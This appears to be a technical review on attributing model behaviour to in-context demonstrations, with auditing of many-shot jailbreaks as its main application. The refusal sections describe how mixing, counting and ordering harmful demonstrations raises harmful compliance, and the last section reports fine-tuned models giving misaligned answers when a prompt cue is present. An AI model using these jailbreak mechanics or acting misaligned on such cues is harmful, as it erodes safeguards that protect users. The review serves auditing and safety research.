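Two hundred coefficients are a lot for a person to interpret, even though they may be a small share of the possible ones. The SPEX and ProxySPEX papers both acknowledge this. A four-way interaction of −0.1 has no obvious meaning until the auditor also knows the scores of the pairs and triples inside it.

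Supporters can answer that a computer can read the list instead. ProxySPEX uses its coefficients to find the $r$ inputs that, removed together, would change the predicted output most. In tests on the language model itself, removing these inputs changed the output over 20% more than removing those with the largest linear weights. An auditor could use the same method to propose a stopping set without understanding every coefficient, then delete that set and measure compliance. This test would expose a bad proposal, but it would not show whether a smaller set exists.

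This answer helps less if the auditor wants an explanation of the behaviour. Qin and colleagues found that the top 3 to 5% of interactions nearly reproduced a model's output on multiple-choice questions. But when they made trivial changes to the surrounding template, such as writing "ANSWERS" for "Answers", 60 to 80% of the large interactions in their case studies changed substantially even though the model's answer stayed the same. When the answer changed, about half of the large interactions reversed sign.

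Some of that instability may come from the Möbius-type terms, which can magnify small differences in output. Interactions among a few words were more stable than those among many, and adding worked examples to the prompt made models less sensitive overall. Even so, an auditor who finds a large interaction among three demonstrations should repeat the measurement with slightly different formatting before naming those three as the cause.

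## Whether examples add up in ordinary tasks

How strongly examples interact in real models partly determines which view of additive scores is right. Most measurements come from ordinary tasks, such as naming a country's capital or putting a verb into the past tense. Some researchers have tested whether a weighted sum predicts the model's accuracy, and others have tested whether the signals from the examples add up inside the model. The internal signals come close to adding up, but auditors need a different sum.

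### Predicting accuracy with a weighted sum

Nguyen and Wong computed influence scores and also fitted linear surrogates to the accuracy of many prompts, which they used to predict accuracy on held-out prompts. They report "strong linear trends across the board" for nine tasks. The task whose accuracy was hardest to predict had the smallest test set, so noise may explain its weaker result.

This supports additive scores but does not test deletion. For each model and task, every prompt had the same number of examples, so the surrogates captured the effect of replacing an example, not of removing one. If accuracy depended only on the number of examples, it would be the same for all these prompts, and the test could not reveal that dependence. Each accuracy was also an average over 200 questions, which can look like a smooth sum even if the answer to each question flips at a different point.

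One comparison in the same experiments counts against strict additivity. If each example contributed the same amount regardless of the others in the prompt, accuracy with that example alone would identify good examples as well as influence scores from full prompts do. Nguyen and Wong compared seven ways of picking good examples and ranked them on each task, with 1 as the best. One-example accuracy had an average rank of 4.24, barely better than random selection at 4.37, while influence scores averaged 2.96. Some of that gap may be noise, since each one-example score came from a single prompt. But one-example accuracy was nearly as good as influence scores at finding bad examples (average ranks of 2.96 and 2.90), so the noise can't have been overwhelming.

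### What a function vector is

The internal evidence concerns function vectors. When a prompt contains examples of a task, a small number of attention heads gather information about the task at the last token, just before the model answers. The function vector is the sum of those heads' outputs. If researchers take the vector from a prompt about capitals and add it to the model's internal state on a prompt containing only the word "China", the model tends to answer "Beijing".

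Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, a different group from the one behind TracLLM, studied how the examples in a single prompt combine to form this vector. They first found the relevant heads in three steps:

1. Record each head's average output at the last token on normal prompts for a task.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer shows what the task is.
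3. Put the recorded average back into one head at a time and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

The function-vector heads are those with the largest rises across tasks. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model used for most of the main results, the researchers used 20 of the 208 heads. They judged a vector by adding it to prompts without examples and measuring accuracy, keeping the best result over a range of layers and strengths.

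Function vectors may not work equally well in every model. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that they mostly take effect at particular tokens, such as the colon before an answer. It also reports no success in making them work this way on Gemma 3.

### How well the sum fits

To get a vector for one example, Wang and colleagues blocked the last token's attention to all the other examples. It could still attend to example $i$ and to the real request. Write $f$ for the function vector of the whole prompt and $f_i$ for the vector obtained in this way. They then fitted

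$$f \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i f_i$$

by least squares, with one set of weights for a whole batch of prompts. The main tests used five ordinary tasks and five with ambiguous examples, in prompts of 3, 5 or 10 examples. On Gemma-2-2B, the mean cosine similarity between the sum and the real vector was at least 0.925, and the mean R² was at least 0.875. The sum also worked as a function vector. When the researchers added it to prompts without examples, it recovered most of the accuracy that the real vector gave.

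A small check with 20 examples gave looser fits, with R² between 0.69 and 0.90 across two tasks and two sizes of Gemma-2. The sum reached between 82% and 112% of the real vector's accuracy. The highest figure came from the prompt type with the worst fit, so a vector can evidently work without a close geometric match.

A head's output is by definition a weighted sum of what it reads, but Wang and colleagues argue that their result is not trivial because the weights depend on the whole prompt, so a single fixed set need not fit many prompts. They also ran two control tests. The fit fell to about zero when they scrambled the directions of the example vectors, but R² usually stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when they used example vectors from the wrong prompts.

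In the second control, the vectors come from other prompts and most of the fit remains, so examples of the same task must produce largely the same vector. This makes it plausible that the examples can replace one another, in which case leave-one-out scores would be near zero.

In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) found causal evidence for this kind of substitution in Gemma-2-2B. They replaced the information passing from each example's answer to the last token with information from a different example of the same task, and performance held up. Performance mostly collapsed when the replacement no longer showed the task.

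### Earlier examples change how later ones count

The model processes each example in light of the earlier ones before the last token gathers information from them. Bakalova and colleagues tested how much this matters by cutting the links between examples, so that each could contribute only on its own. Gemma-2-2B kept at least 85% of its full accuracy on three of five tasks, but less than 60% on the other two, capitalising words and naming capitals. Restoring a few links between examples brought accuracy with ten examples back to at least 90% of the full model's on all five tasks. The separate contributions of the examples therefore do not account for the model's behaviour on two of the tasks.

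Wang and colleagues studied the effect of these links with prompts in which about two thirds of the examples were ambiguous. In their past-tense task, for instance, "let: let" could mean "give the past tense" or "copy the word", while "make: made" shows that the task is about tense. With ten examples, three of them clear, the clear ones got 61% of the relevant heads' attention in the intact model, but 32% when the researchers isolated the examples from one another.

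The fitted weights shift in the same way. The table shows them for five-example prompts in the past-tense task, with the clear examples always in the second and fourth positions.

| Setting | Example 1 | Example 2 (clear) | Example 3 | Example 4 (clear) | Example 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples isolated | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Intact model | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.50 | −0.01 |

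When the examples are isolated, the last one has the largest weight, partly because these heads favour recent text. In the intact model, its weight is about zero. The links between examples have a milder effect on unambiguous tasks. In prompts with ten examples, these links spread attention more evenly and shift it somewhat towards the earlier examples.

### Routing against content

The links between examples could improve the function vector in two ways. They could change how much the attention heads draw from each example (routing) or what information they draw from it (content). The heads compute these separately, using queries and keys for routing and values for content.

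Wang and colleagues separated the effects of routing and content with a two-by-two test. They took each from either the intact model or the model with isolated examples, and measured the quality of the function vector in all four combinations. They then split the total improvement between routing and content with a two-part Shapley value, and counted each one as active if its share was at least 0.05.

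The experiments used six models from the Gemma and Llama families. On the ambiguous tasks, routing was active in 146 of 180 configurations and content in 56. Only three configurations improved through content alone. On the ordinary tasks, routing was active in 37 of 90 configurations, content in 17, and neither in 48.

Shapley values always add up to the total improvement, so the two shares would do so whether or not routing and content interact. Wang and colleagues write as if this held only when the effects were additive. The four separate measurements, which they also plot, are better evidence of whether the effects are additive.

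The researchers also tested what causes this routing. When they computed the last token's query with examples from an unrelated task, attention usually moved from the clear examples to the ambiguous ones. When they changed only the real request, total attention to the examples usually fell, while the preference for clear ones changed less. Capitalisation was the main exception. So on most of the ambiguous tasks, how much one example contributes depends on the other examples in the prompt, which counts as an interaction in an audit.

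### Why this is not additivity under removal

Two features of the method mean that $w_i f_i$ is neither the change in behaviour an auditor would see after deleting demonstration $i$ nor the part of the function vector that would disappear.

Each weight belongs to a position across a batch of prompts, not to a particular example in one prompt. The 0.50 in the table applies to whatever clear example stood in fourth place. It suits these prompts because the clear examples always stood in the same two places. If their places varied from prompt to prompt, no single weight for fourth place could fit both kinds of example. The weights also apply only to prompts of one length, so the fit does not determine what they would be after an example is deleted.

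Second, an example's vector may contain information from earlier examples, because the masking procedure restricts only the last token's attention. In the intact model, the tokens of example 4 can still attend to examples 1 to 3, so $f_4$ represents example 4 as processed after the first three. If the auditor deletes example 1, $f_2$, $f_3$ and $f_4$ can all change, and so can their weights.

Wang and colleagues also extracted vectors with all links between the examples blocked, and a weighted sum again fitted the whole vector. With the links blocked, each $f_i$ depends only on its own example and the request, whereas vectors from the intact model may mix information from several examples. However, this second fit describes an altered model, which performs much worse on some tasks.

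The researchers limit their claim to the formation of the function vector and say that examples may still interact or compete elsewhere in the model.

### An example that matters only beside another

In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) tested whether common scoring methods could find the decisive example in a prompt. Most examples in their prompts fit two rules, and one example, when compared with any other, shows which rule is right.

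In one task, the model turns one string of letters into another. Suppose that the prompt contains

- aa → aaaa
- hh → hhhh
- vvv → vvvvvv

and asks about a single i. The first two examples fit "add two letters" and "double the length". The third fits "double the length" and "add three letters". Only doubling fits all of them, so the answer is ii. The decisive example does not settle the rule by itself, and neither do the others without it.

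The pattern is slightly different when the correct rule is to add two. The decisive example is vvv → vvvvv. No whole-number multiplication turns three letters into five, so a person who knew the two kinds of rule could work out the answer from that example alone. Ye and colleagues infer from zero-shot accuracies at or below chance that the models could not. If "zero-shot" has its usual meaning of a prompt with no examples, a test with only the decisive example would have been more convincing.

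In the doubling version, a prompt might contain the decisive example and nine ambiguous ones. If the model always answers correctly when the examples settle the rule and half the time otherwise, removing the decisive example lowers accuracy from 1 to 0.5, so its leave-one-out score is 0.5. The others each score 0. The decisive example's Shapley value is 0.45, because it raises accuracy by 0.5 in the nine-tenths of orderings where it isn't added first. The other nine share the remaining 0.05. Both methods rank the decisive example highest, but neither shows that it has no effect alone, or that removing all nine of the others would also lower accuracy to 0.5.

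### How the scoring methods did

Ye and colleagues tested six open models from the Llama-2, Gemma-2 and Mistral families, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They used five tasks with a decisive example and one simple memory task, each with 360 questions and prompts of 10, 50 or 100 examples. They fine-tuned the models on these tasks, so that nearly all of the models could solve the problems, and left out questions that a model got wrong.

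Top-1 accuracy is the share of questions on which the decisive example has the highest score. Top-2 accuracy is the share on which it has one of the two highest scores, a looser standard used because the model needs to compare the decisive example with at least one other. With ten examples, random guessing would give 10% top-1 and 20% top-2 accuracy.

The methods included input erasure, a leave-one-out score in which the researchers blocked attention to the example instead of deleting its text. They also used the gradient norm, which measures how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each token, and Integrated Gradients, with a path from a blank input to the real prompt. In another method, they asked the model which example had been most helpful.

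Erasure generally did best, as Ye and colleagues expected, because the design favours it. The gradient norm usually came next. Integrated Gradients had the lowest accuracy of the gradient-based methods on all six tasks. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because a prompt halfway between blank and real may specify a different task, so the gradients collected there would not apply to the real one.

No method was reliable across tasks and models. In larger models, gradient-based scores tended to get worse, while asking the model tended to work better. With more examples, the model's own answers got worse but the gradient-based scores did not.

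Erasure directly measures the effect of removing an example, so its errors need a closer look. The table shows erasure's accuracy on Gemma-2-2B and the model's accuracy when the prompt contained no decisive example.

| Task | Correct without the decisive example, rule A / rule B | Erasure, top-1 | Erasure, top-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position or odd one out | 98.0% / 0.5% | 56.0% | 58.2% |
| Add or multiply | 34.5% / 65.5% | 92.2% | 93.1% |
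| Tense or article | 98.0% / 2.0% | 50.0% | 52.5% |
| Adjective or title case | 68.5% / 31.5% | 51.1% | 59.0% |

On the first and third tasks, the model nearly always defaults to rule A. Rule A is correct half the time, and in those cases the model doesn't need the decisive example. If erasure always found the decisive example when rule A was wrong and picked at random when it was right, its top-1 accuracy would be 55%, close to the results. This default doesn't explain the last task as easily, because the model's preference there is about as weak as in "add or multiply", where erasure does very well.

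Ye and colleagues treat these cases as failures of erasure, but for an audit, many of them are correct answers. If the model would have applied rule A anyway, deleting the decisive example changes nothing, and a score near zero is accurate. The benchmark tests whether a method finds the example that settles the rule, while a leave-one-out score measures whether the model depended on that example.

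A smaller test is less encouraging for audits of models that reason before answering. Ye and colleagues let an instruction-tuned Gemma-2-27B write out its reasoning on "add or multiply", then scored each example's contribution to the final answer. All four erasure and gradient methods had top-1 accuracy between 9% and 15%, about the level of guessing. Erasure assigned 82% of the total score to the reasoning text. The examples may still have shaped that reasoning, but a score computed only at the final answer misses most of their effect.

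### Two verdicts on Integrated Gradients

In the 2025 workshop paper *Integrated Gradients Provides Faithful Language Model Attributions for In-Context Learning*, Datta, Wang and colleagues reach the more favourable conclusion that Integrated Gradients reliably captures how individual examples influence a model's predictions. Later examples generally get higher scores, a pattern researchers have also found using other kinds of method.

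The two results conflict less than their titles suggest. Ye and colleagues knew in advance which example settled the rule, put it at a random position after the first example, and checked whether it received the highest score. Datta and colleagues studied whether the scores track influence on predictions, including the bias towards later examples. A score can track influence well on ordinary prompts, where each example is somewhat useful by itself, and still miss an example that matters only by comparison with another.

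Agreement about position is also fairly weak support, because a method that scored examples only by their place in the prompt would reproduce the bias towards later examples without detecting anything about their content. The test by Ye and colleagues is closer to the task of an auditor who needs to pick out one demonstration among many similar ones, although its artificial rules are very unlike a real prompt. Neither study shows how well Shapley values or linear surrogates would do, and Ye and colleagues explicitly leave SHAP and LIME for later work.

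### An exact sum with no removal effects

Signals can add up exactly inside a model even when the effects of removing examples do not add up at all. This happens in the theoretical model that Wang and colleagues use to explain their findings. The model has one attention head, whose weights always total 1, and must identify which of two tasks the examples show. They argue that in the best solution every clear example of a task produces the same vector, $u$. When a prompt contains at least one clear example, the ambiguous ones get no attention.

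Take five demonstrations, with clear ones in second and fourth place. If the head divides its attention equally between them, the function vector is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}u + \tfrac{1}{2}u = u$$

The sum is exact, and each clear example appears to supply half of the vector. But if one of them is deleted, the other gets all the attention, and the vector is still $u$. Both leave-one-out scores are therefore zero, even though deleting both examples leaves the model with no way to identify the task. In the terms used earlier, either clear example is enough, and the smallest stopping set contains both.

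Real attention is less tidy than this, but its weights do have a fixed total, so when one example is removed, the others receive some of its share. Wang and colleagues suggest that this kind of redundancy may help explain why accuracy tends to level off as a prompt gets more examples.

The step from the function vector to the answer can also break additivity. Suppose three demonstrations each add one unit to a signal, with no competition for attention, and the model performs the task once the signal reaches a threshold. Thresholds of three, two and one units give the earlier rules "all three needed", "any two enough" and "any one enough". The internal sum is the same in all three cases, but the smallest stopping sets differ. An auditor who fit the internal signal perfectly would therefore still have to delete demonstrations and measure the result to find the stopping set.

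## Whether examples add up when the behaviour is refusal

In the previous section, demonstrations showed a model which task to perform. In a jailbreak, they work against behaviour that developers trained into the model, so their effects may combine differently. The most direct evidence comes from Dai and Patel, who varied the number of demonstrations of harmful and benign compliance in a prompt and measured how often models complied with a new harmful request.

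### Mixing harmful and benign demonstrations

The experiments used four open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-OSS-20B. Each prompt contained up to 128 demonstrations, presented as earlier turns of the conversation, and then one of 1,404 harmful requests from three safety benchmarks. Each request ran twice with different randomly chosen demonstrations, which gave 2,808 responses per condition. An automatic classifier labelled each response as a refusal or not. With no demonstrations, compliance ranged from 10.3% for GPT-OSS to 33.8% for Llama.

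Dai and Patel compared three hypotheses about a prompt with $N_h$ harmful and $N_b$ benign demonstrations:

- Under the total-count hypothesis, compliance depends only on $N_h + N_b$. The demonstrations teach a general rule that the assistant complies, whatever the requests are about.
- Under the harmful-count hypothesis, compliance depends only on $N_h$. Models already answer harmless requests, so more examples of this give them no new information.
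- Under the joint-count hypothesis, both numbers matter. Benign demonstrations may raise compliance with harmful requests (amplification) or lower it (dilution).

To test the total-count hypothesis, they fixed the total number of examples at 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 and varied the harmful share from 0% to 100% in steps of 25%. They used a chi-squared test to check whether compliance differed between the five mixes by more than chance would explain. It did at every total in Llama, OLMo and Gemma, and compliance generally rose with the harmful share.

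GPT-OSS hardly responded to the demonstrations. The test found differences at four of the six totals when the benign demonstrations were ordinary chat, at two when they were harmless requests on safety-related topics, and at none when they were harmless rewrites of the harmful requests. Dai and Patel's conclusion that all four models distinguish the two kinds of demonstration is therefore too strong for GPT-OSS. The other three models showed the same trends with all three sources of benign demonstrations, so differences in length or topic are unlikely to explain those trends.

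Dai and Patel next fixed the number of harmful demonstrations at 8, 16 or 32, varied the number of benign ones, and fitted a logistic regression to the responses:

$$\text{log-odds of compliance} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log(N_h + 1) + \beta_2 \log(N_b + 1)$$

The sign of $\beta_2$ distinguishes amplification from dilution. The last column of the table applies the equation, with natural logarithms, to 32 benign demonstrations.

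| Model | $\beta_2$ | Result | Odds of compliance after adding 32 benign demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.178 | Dilution | 0.54 times as high |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.201 | Dilution | 0.50 times as high |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.012 | Not significant | 0.96 times as high |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | Slight amplification | 1.12 times as high |

None of the three hypotheses is about additivity. Harmful demonstrations could have positive scores and benign ones negative or zero scores, and the scores could still add up. Rejecting the total-count hypothesis shows only that the two kinds of demonstration have different effects. "Joint" means that both counts matter, not that the two kinds interact.

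### Additive between the two kinds, but not within either

The fitted equation adds a function of the number of harmful demonstrations to a function of the number of benign ones. In the equation, 32 benign demonstrations therefore have the same effect on the log-odds whether they appear with 8 harmful demonstrations or 32.

Demonstrations of the same kind can substitute for one another, because their combined effect grows only logarithmically with their number. In Llama, the first benign demonstration shifts the log-odds by −0.124 and the 32nd by about −0.005. All 32 together shift them by −0.62, but their leave-one-out scores add up to only −0.18. The Shapley values add up to −0.62, but each is −0.019, about three and a half times the effect of removing one demonstration from the full prompt.

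Effects this small are also hard to measure. With 32 demonstrations of each kind, Llama complied with about 41% of requests. According to the equation, deleting one benign demonstration would raise compliance by 0.13 percentage points, and an auditor would need about a million responses to each prompt to distinguish that change from noise. Deleting all 32 would raise compliance by about 15 points, which an auditor could detect with a few hundred responses.

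Both patterns are built into the equation, though. To test whether benign demonstrations matter more when there are fewer harmful ones, Dai and Patel would have had to add a product term, $\beta_3 \log(N_h+1)\log(N_b+1)$, and check whether $\beta_3$ was close to zero. A fit without that term cannot show that the term is unnecessary. The logarithms also force each extra demonstration to have a smaller effect than the last.

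In *Compression and Conditional Effects*, Rainey (2015) warns political scientists about leaving out the product term. A logistic curve flattens near 0 and 1, so the effect of one factor on the probability always depends on the level of the others, even without a product term. Rainey shows that researchers who omit the term are biased towards finding interactions, and that including it removes most of the bias. The equation fitted to refusals has no product term, so it implies interactions in compliance rates and none in log-odds, whatever the data look like.

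Some of the published rates allow a rough check of the equation. Llama complied with 33.8% of requests when it had no demonstrations. With 64 demonstrations, compliance was 10.5 percentage points lower than this when 16 of them were harmful and 7.0 points higher when 32 were. When these rates are converted to log-odds and the estimated effect of the benign demonstrations is subtracted, the first 16 harmful demonstrations add 0.17 and the next 16 add 0.75. The equation implies that the first 16 should instead add about four times as much as the next 16.

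So the equation does not extend to an empty prompt, which is unsurprising because the fit used only 8, 16 and 32 harmful demonstrations. The first few harmful demonstrations may have little effect, or benign demonstrations may have a stronger effect when harmful ones are scarce. The second possibility would be an interaction of the kind the equation leaves out.

The same figures matter for stopping sets, because they show that an auditor can't assume a larger deletion is safer. With 16 harmful and 48 benign demonstrations, Llama complied with about 23% of requests, and deleting all 64 would raise compliance to 34%.

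All these rates are also averages over many requests and random draws of demonstrations. As with accuracy in ordinary tasks, the average can change smoothly even if each request has its own threshold. An auditor who investigates one request may therefore face a case closer to the earlier example with a threshold among 128 demonstrations.

### The same prompt on two scales

Whether demonstrations interact depends partly on the scale used to measure compliance. If the log-odds of compliance are −4 with no demonstrations and each demonstration adds exactly 1, the effects are additive in log-odds. The table shows the corresponding compliance rates.

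| Demonstrations in the prompt | Log-odds | Compliance | Fall in compliance when one is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0.02 | – |
| 1 | −3 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 2 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.15 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.03 |

The demonstrations in the four-shot and eight-shot prompts differ only in number. With four, removing one lowers compliance by 0.23, and the leave-one-out scores add up to 0.92, nearly twice the actual rise in compliance of 0.48, so the demonstrations appear to depend on each other. With eight, removing one lowers compliance by 0.03, and the scores add up to 0.24, a quarter of the actual rise of 0.96, so the demonstrations appear to be redundant.

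Other fields ran into this problem long ago. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* (2025), a psychology paper, points out that converting probabilities to an unbounded scale can remove some interactions. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* (2022) compares an additive scale, based on differences in risk, with a multiplicative one, based on ratios. If two factors both cause an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on at least one of these scales. A claim that two demonstrations don't interact is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the scale.

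A change of scale cannot remove every interaction. *Annual Research Review* (2021), on early risk factors for developmental disorders, makes an exception for factors that raise risk in one group and lower it in another. A demonstration can likewise raise compliance on its own and lower it when added to another demonstration. Log-odds always rise and fall with the compliance rate, so this reversal appears on both scales.

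The same review recommends absolute rates for public health and a multiplicative scale for its own question about mechanism. The distinction also applies to audits. Auditors should report compliance rates, because the harm a prompt does depends on how often the model complies, and the behaviour counts as stopped when that rate falls below some limit. But if the effects are closer to additive in log-odds, scores on that scale will better predict the effects of untested deletions.

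The auditor can fit scores in log-odds and convert the predictions back into rates. In the example with eight demonstrations, suppose the auditor wants compliance below 0.20, which means log-odds below −1.39. The log-odds start at 4 and fall by 1 with each deletion, so the auditor correctly predicts that six deletions are needed. Shapley values computed on rates are 0.12 each, which would lead the auditor to predict seven. With leave-one-out scores computed on rates, the predicted compliance is still about 0.75 after all eight demonstrations are deleted.

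### Demonstrations as evidence

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, found that harmful compliance grows predictably with the number of harmful demonstrations. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer an explanation for this kind of growth that treats each demonstration as evidence about how the model should respond. This explanation is also the best argument for measuring in log-odds.

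Let $c$ be a manner of responding, such as a particular persona, let $c'$ be its absence, and let $x$ be the demonstrations. Bayes' theorem then gives

$$\log \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \log \frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}$$

The first term on the right is the prior, or how likely this way of responding was before any demonstrations. The second term is the evidence from the demonstrations. If the demonstrations are independent pieces of evidence, the second term is a sum with one part for each demonstration, and additive attribution would be exact in log-odds.

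Bigelow and colleagues tested their account mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model up to 128 yes/no answers that fitted a persona, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist, and measured how likely it was to answer the next question in the same way. They also steered the model by adding a vector for the persona, scaled by a strength $m$, to its internal state. Their final equation for $N$ examples is

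$$\text{log-odds} = b + a\,m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $b$ is the prior and $a$ and $\gamma$ set the sizes of the two effects. The predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities. The equation also predicted the number of examples at which the persona's answer became more likely than not, with a correlation of 0.97.

The exponent $\alpha$ allows for earlier findings that evidence from examples grows more slowly than their number. When $\alpha$ is above zero, later examples add less, even in log-odds. With $b = -4$, $\gamma = 1$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and no steering, 16 examples add 4 to the log-odds, which brings the probability to 50%. Removing one example lowers the log-odds by only 0.13, so the 16 leave-one-out scores add up to about 2, half the actual effect. In general, the scores add up to roughly a fraction $1 - \alpha$ of the total effect.

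The correlation of 0.98 is weaker support for additive scores than it looks. Bigelow and colleagues tested their predictions on new steering strengths, not on new sets of examples. Their equation represents examples only by their number, so it treats them all as identical, and they fitted it to average behaviour. They showed that the effects of steering and examples add together, which leaves open whether one example's effect adds to another's. Their main tests also used yes/no questions about personas, not refusals of harmful requests.

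Other equations also fit such curves. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) compared a Bayesian formula with three non-Bayesian ones on seven models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The tests included harmful requests. Most differences in accuracy between the formulas were not significant, and Arora and colleagues say they have not proved that language models are Bayesian learners.

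Their formula also shows how examples can add up exactly as evidence about the task but not in their effect on behaviour. The log-odds that a particular task is the right one grow by the same amount with every example. But the predicted response is a mixture of what the model does under that task and what it does otherwise. Suppose a model complies 80% of the time once it is certain of the task. The log-odds of compliance then can't rise above 1.39, however much evidence the prompt contains. Near that ceiling, further examples have almost no effect on compliance, whether measured as a probability or in log-odds.

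### Scores that change with training

Arora and colleagues used their formula to compare Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Instruction tuning made unsafe behaviour less likely at the start, but enough examples still brought it back. They conclude that this training mostly changes the prior, which would mean that it moves the starting point and leaves the demonstrations' scores about the same.

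Dai and Patel found a case in which the scores changed too. The developers of OLMo-3.1-32B released versions from three successive stages of training, and the coefficient for benign demonstrations differed between them:

| Version | Training just completed | $\beta_2$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Imitating example responses | +0.092 | Amplification |
| DPO | Preferring the better of two responses | −0.011 | Not significant |
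| Final | Reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check | −0.012 | Not significant |

According to the equation, 32 benign demonstrations raise the odds of harmful compliance by 38% in the first version, but Dai and Patel detected no effect in the later ones. They call preference training the critical stage. The comparison shows when the change happened, but it covers only one family of models and one sequence of training. It can't separate the effect of the method from that of the data used at that stage, or show that preference training would have the same effect in other models or training sequences.

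An auditor should measure the scores again whenever the model changes, because a harmless demonstration may contribute to a jailbreak in one version and have no measurable effect in the next, even if the prompt is identical.

### Why scores for sets miss order

If demonstrations were independent pieces of evidence, their order would not matter, because a sum is the same in any order. Dai and Patel tested this with 32 harmful and 32 benign demonstrations in five arrangements. In every model except GPT-OSS, compliance was highest when all the harmful ones came last, just before the request. It was lower when the two kinds alternated or were in random order, and lowest when the harmful ones came first or between two groups of benign ones.

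The gap between harmful-last and harmful-first was about 35 percentage points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo. GPT-OSS varied by only one or two points.

The value function keeps the demonstrations in their original order, so the scores apply only to that order. If the harmful demonstrations come last, an auditor may correctly find that they have high scores without learning that moving them would also have lowered compliance.

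Averaging over many arrangements would not solve this, because the result would describe an average prompt instead of the one under audit. The Shapley value's insertion orders don't help either, since they never move a demonstration within the prompt.

If the harmful demonstrations come first, deleting the benign ones also moves the harmful ones next to the request. A leave-one-out score for the benign group therefore combines the effect of removing the benign demonstrations with the effect of moving the harmful ones. To separate the two, the auditor can first move the benign demonstrations to the front, which changes only the order, and then delete them. In Dai and Patel's regression, the benign demonstrations always came first, so adding more of them did not push the harmful ones further from the request, and the dilution in Llama and Gemma must have some other cause.

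The effect of order depends on the mix of harmful and benign demonstrations, so giving later positions more weight does not fully explain it. If each demonstration had a fixed effect multiplied by a weight that grew towards the end, putting the harmful ones last would always produce the most compliance. With 16 harmful and 48 benign demonstrations, Gemma complied with 51.1% of requests when the harmful ones came last and with 22 to 32% in the other arrangements. But with 48 harmful and 16 benign, alternating the two kinds produced 72.5% compliance, more than the 68.3% with the harmful ones last. Llama also departed from the predicted pattern when few demonstrations were harmful. Putting the harmful ones first produced 19.7% compliance, slightly more than a random order (15.8%) or an alternating one (16.7%).

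### Copying the format without complying

Demonstrations can affect several behaviours at once and in different ways. Dai and Patel began every demonstrated response with the same short phrase, either a neutral "Answer:" or one that signalled willingness to help. They then counted how often the models copied the phrase, separately for refusals and compliant responses.

With equal numbers of harmful and benign demonstrations, Llama used the neutral phrase in 86.9% of its refusals and the willing phrase in 51.5%. Gemma used the willing phrase in 52.1% of its compliant responses but in only 0.1% of its refusals. OLMo was more like Llama, though it copied the phrases less often. Dai and Patel suggest that refusal overrides whatever Gemma learned from the demonstrations, while format and compliance are separate in Llama.

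With 16 harmful and 48 benign demonstrations, Llama copied the neutral phrase very often, even though its compliance was 10.5 points lower than with no demonstrations. If an auditor defines $v(S)$ as the probability of one recorded response that begins with "Answer:", the demonstrations could get high positive scores for teaching the format, even if together they made compliance less likely. This is a further reason to use the compliance rate as the value function instead.

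### When the effect needs something else as well

A prompt can also shift trained behaviours other than refusal. In *emergent misalignment*, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad example starts to give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that some models do this only when the prompt contains a cue that resembles their training data.

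Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. When the prompt asked for answers in a code-like format, GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time, and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2% of the time. Without this request, the rates stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even with 90% insecure code in training. GPT-4o without this fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers. The effect therefore depends on both the prompt and the fine-tuning.

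An auditor who only deletes text from the prompt can't measure the training's part in this interaction, because the value function holds the model fixed. In the fine-tuned GPT-4o, the cue has a leave-one-out score of about 22 percentage points, and removing it stops the behaviour. But the same words are harmless in the original model, so an auditor who blamed the cue alone would leave the training problem in place. Comparing the cue's scores in the original and fine-tuned models would reveal that problem.

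Averages can hide interactions here too. The overall rate of misaligned answers rose steadily with the share of insecure code, but the rate for some questions peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. Dubiński and colleagues trained extra models to check this pattern and concluded that it was not noise.

In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind AttriBoT, found a similar dependence within the prompt. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro examples of harmful financial advice and asked it unrelated questions, varying whether the prompt presented the advice as behaviour to continue. The model gave misaligned answers 54.3% of the time when harmful advice was combined with that framing, and 0% of the time with harmful advice alone or with the framing and safe advice. The effect did not appear in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5.

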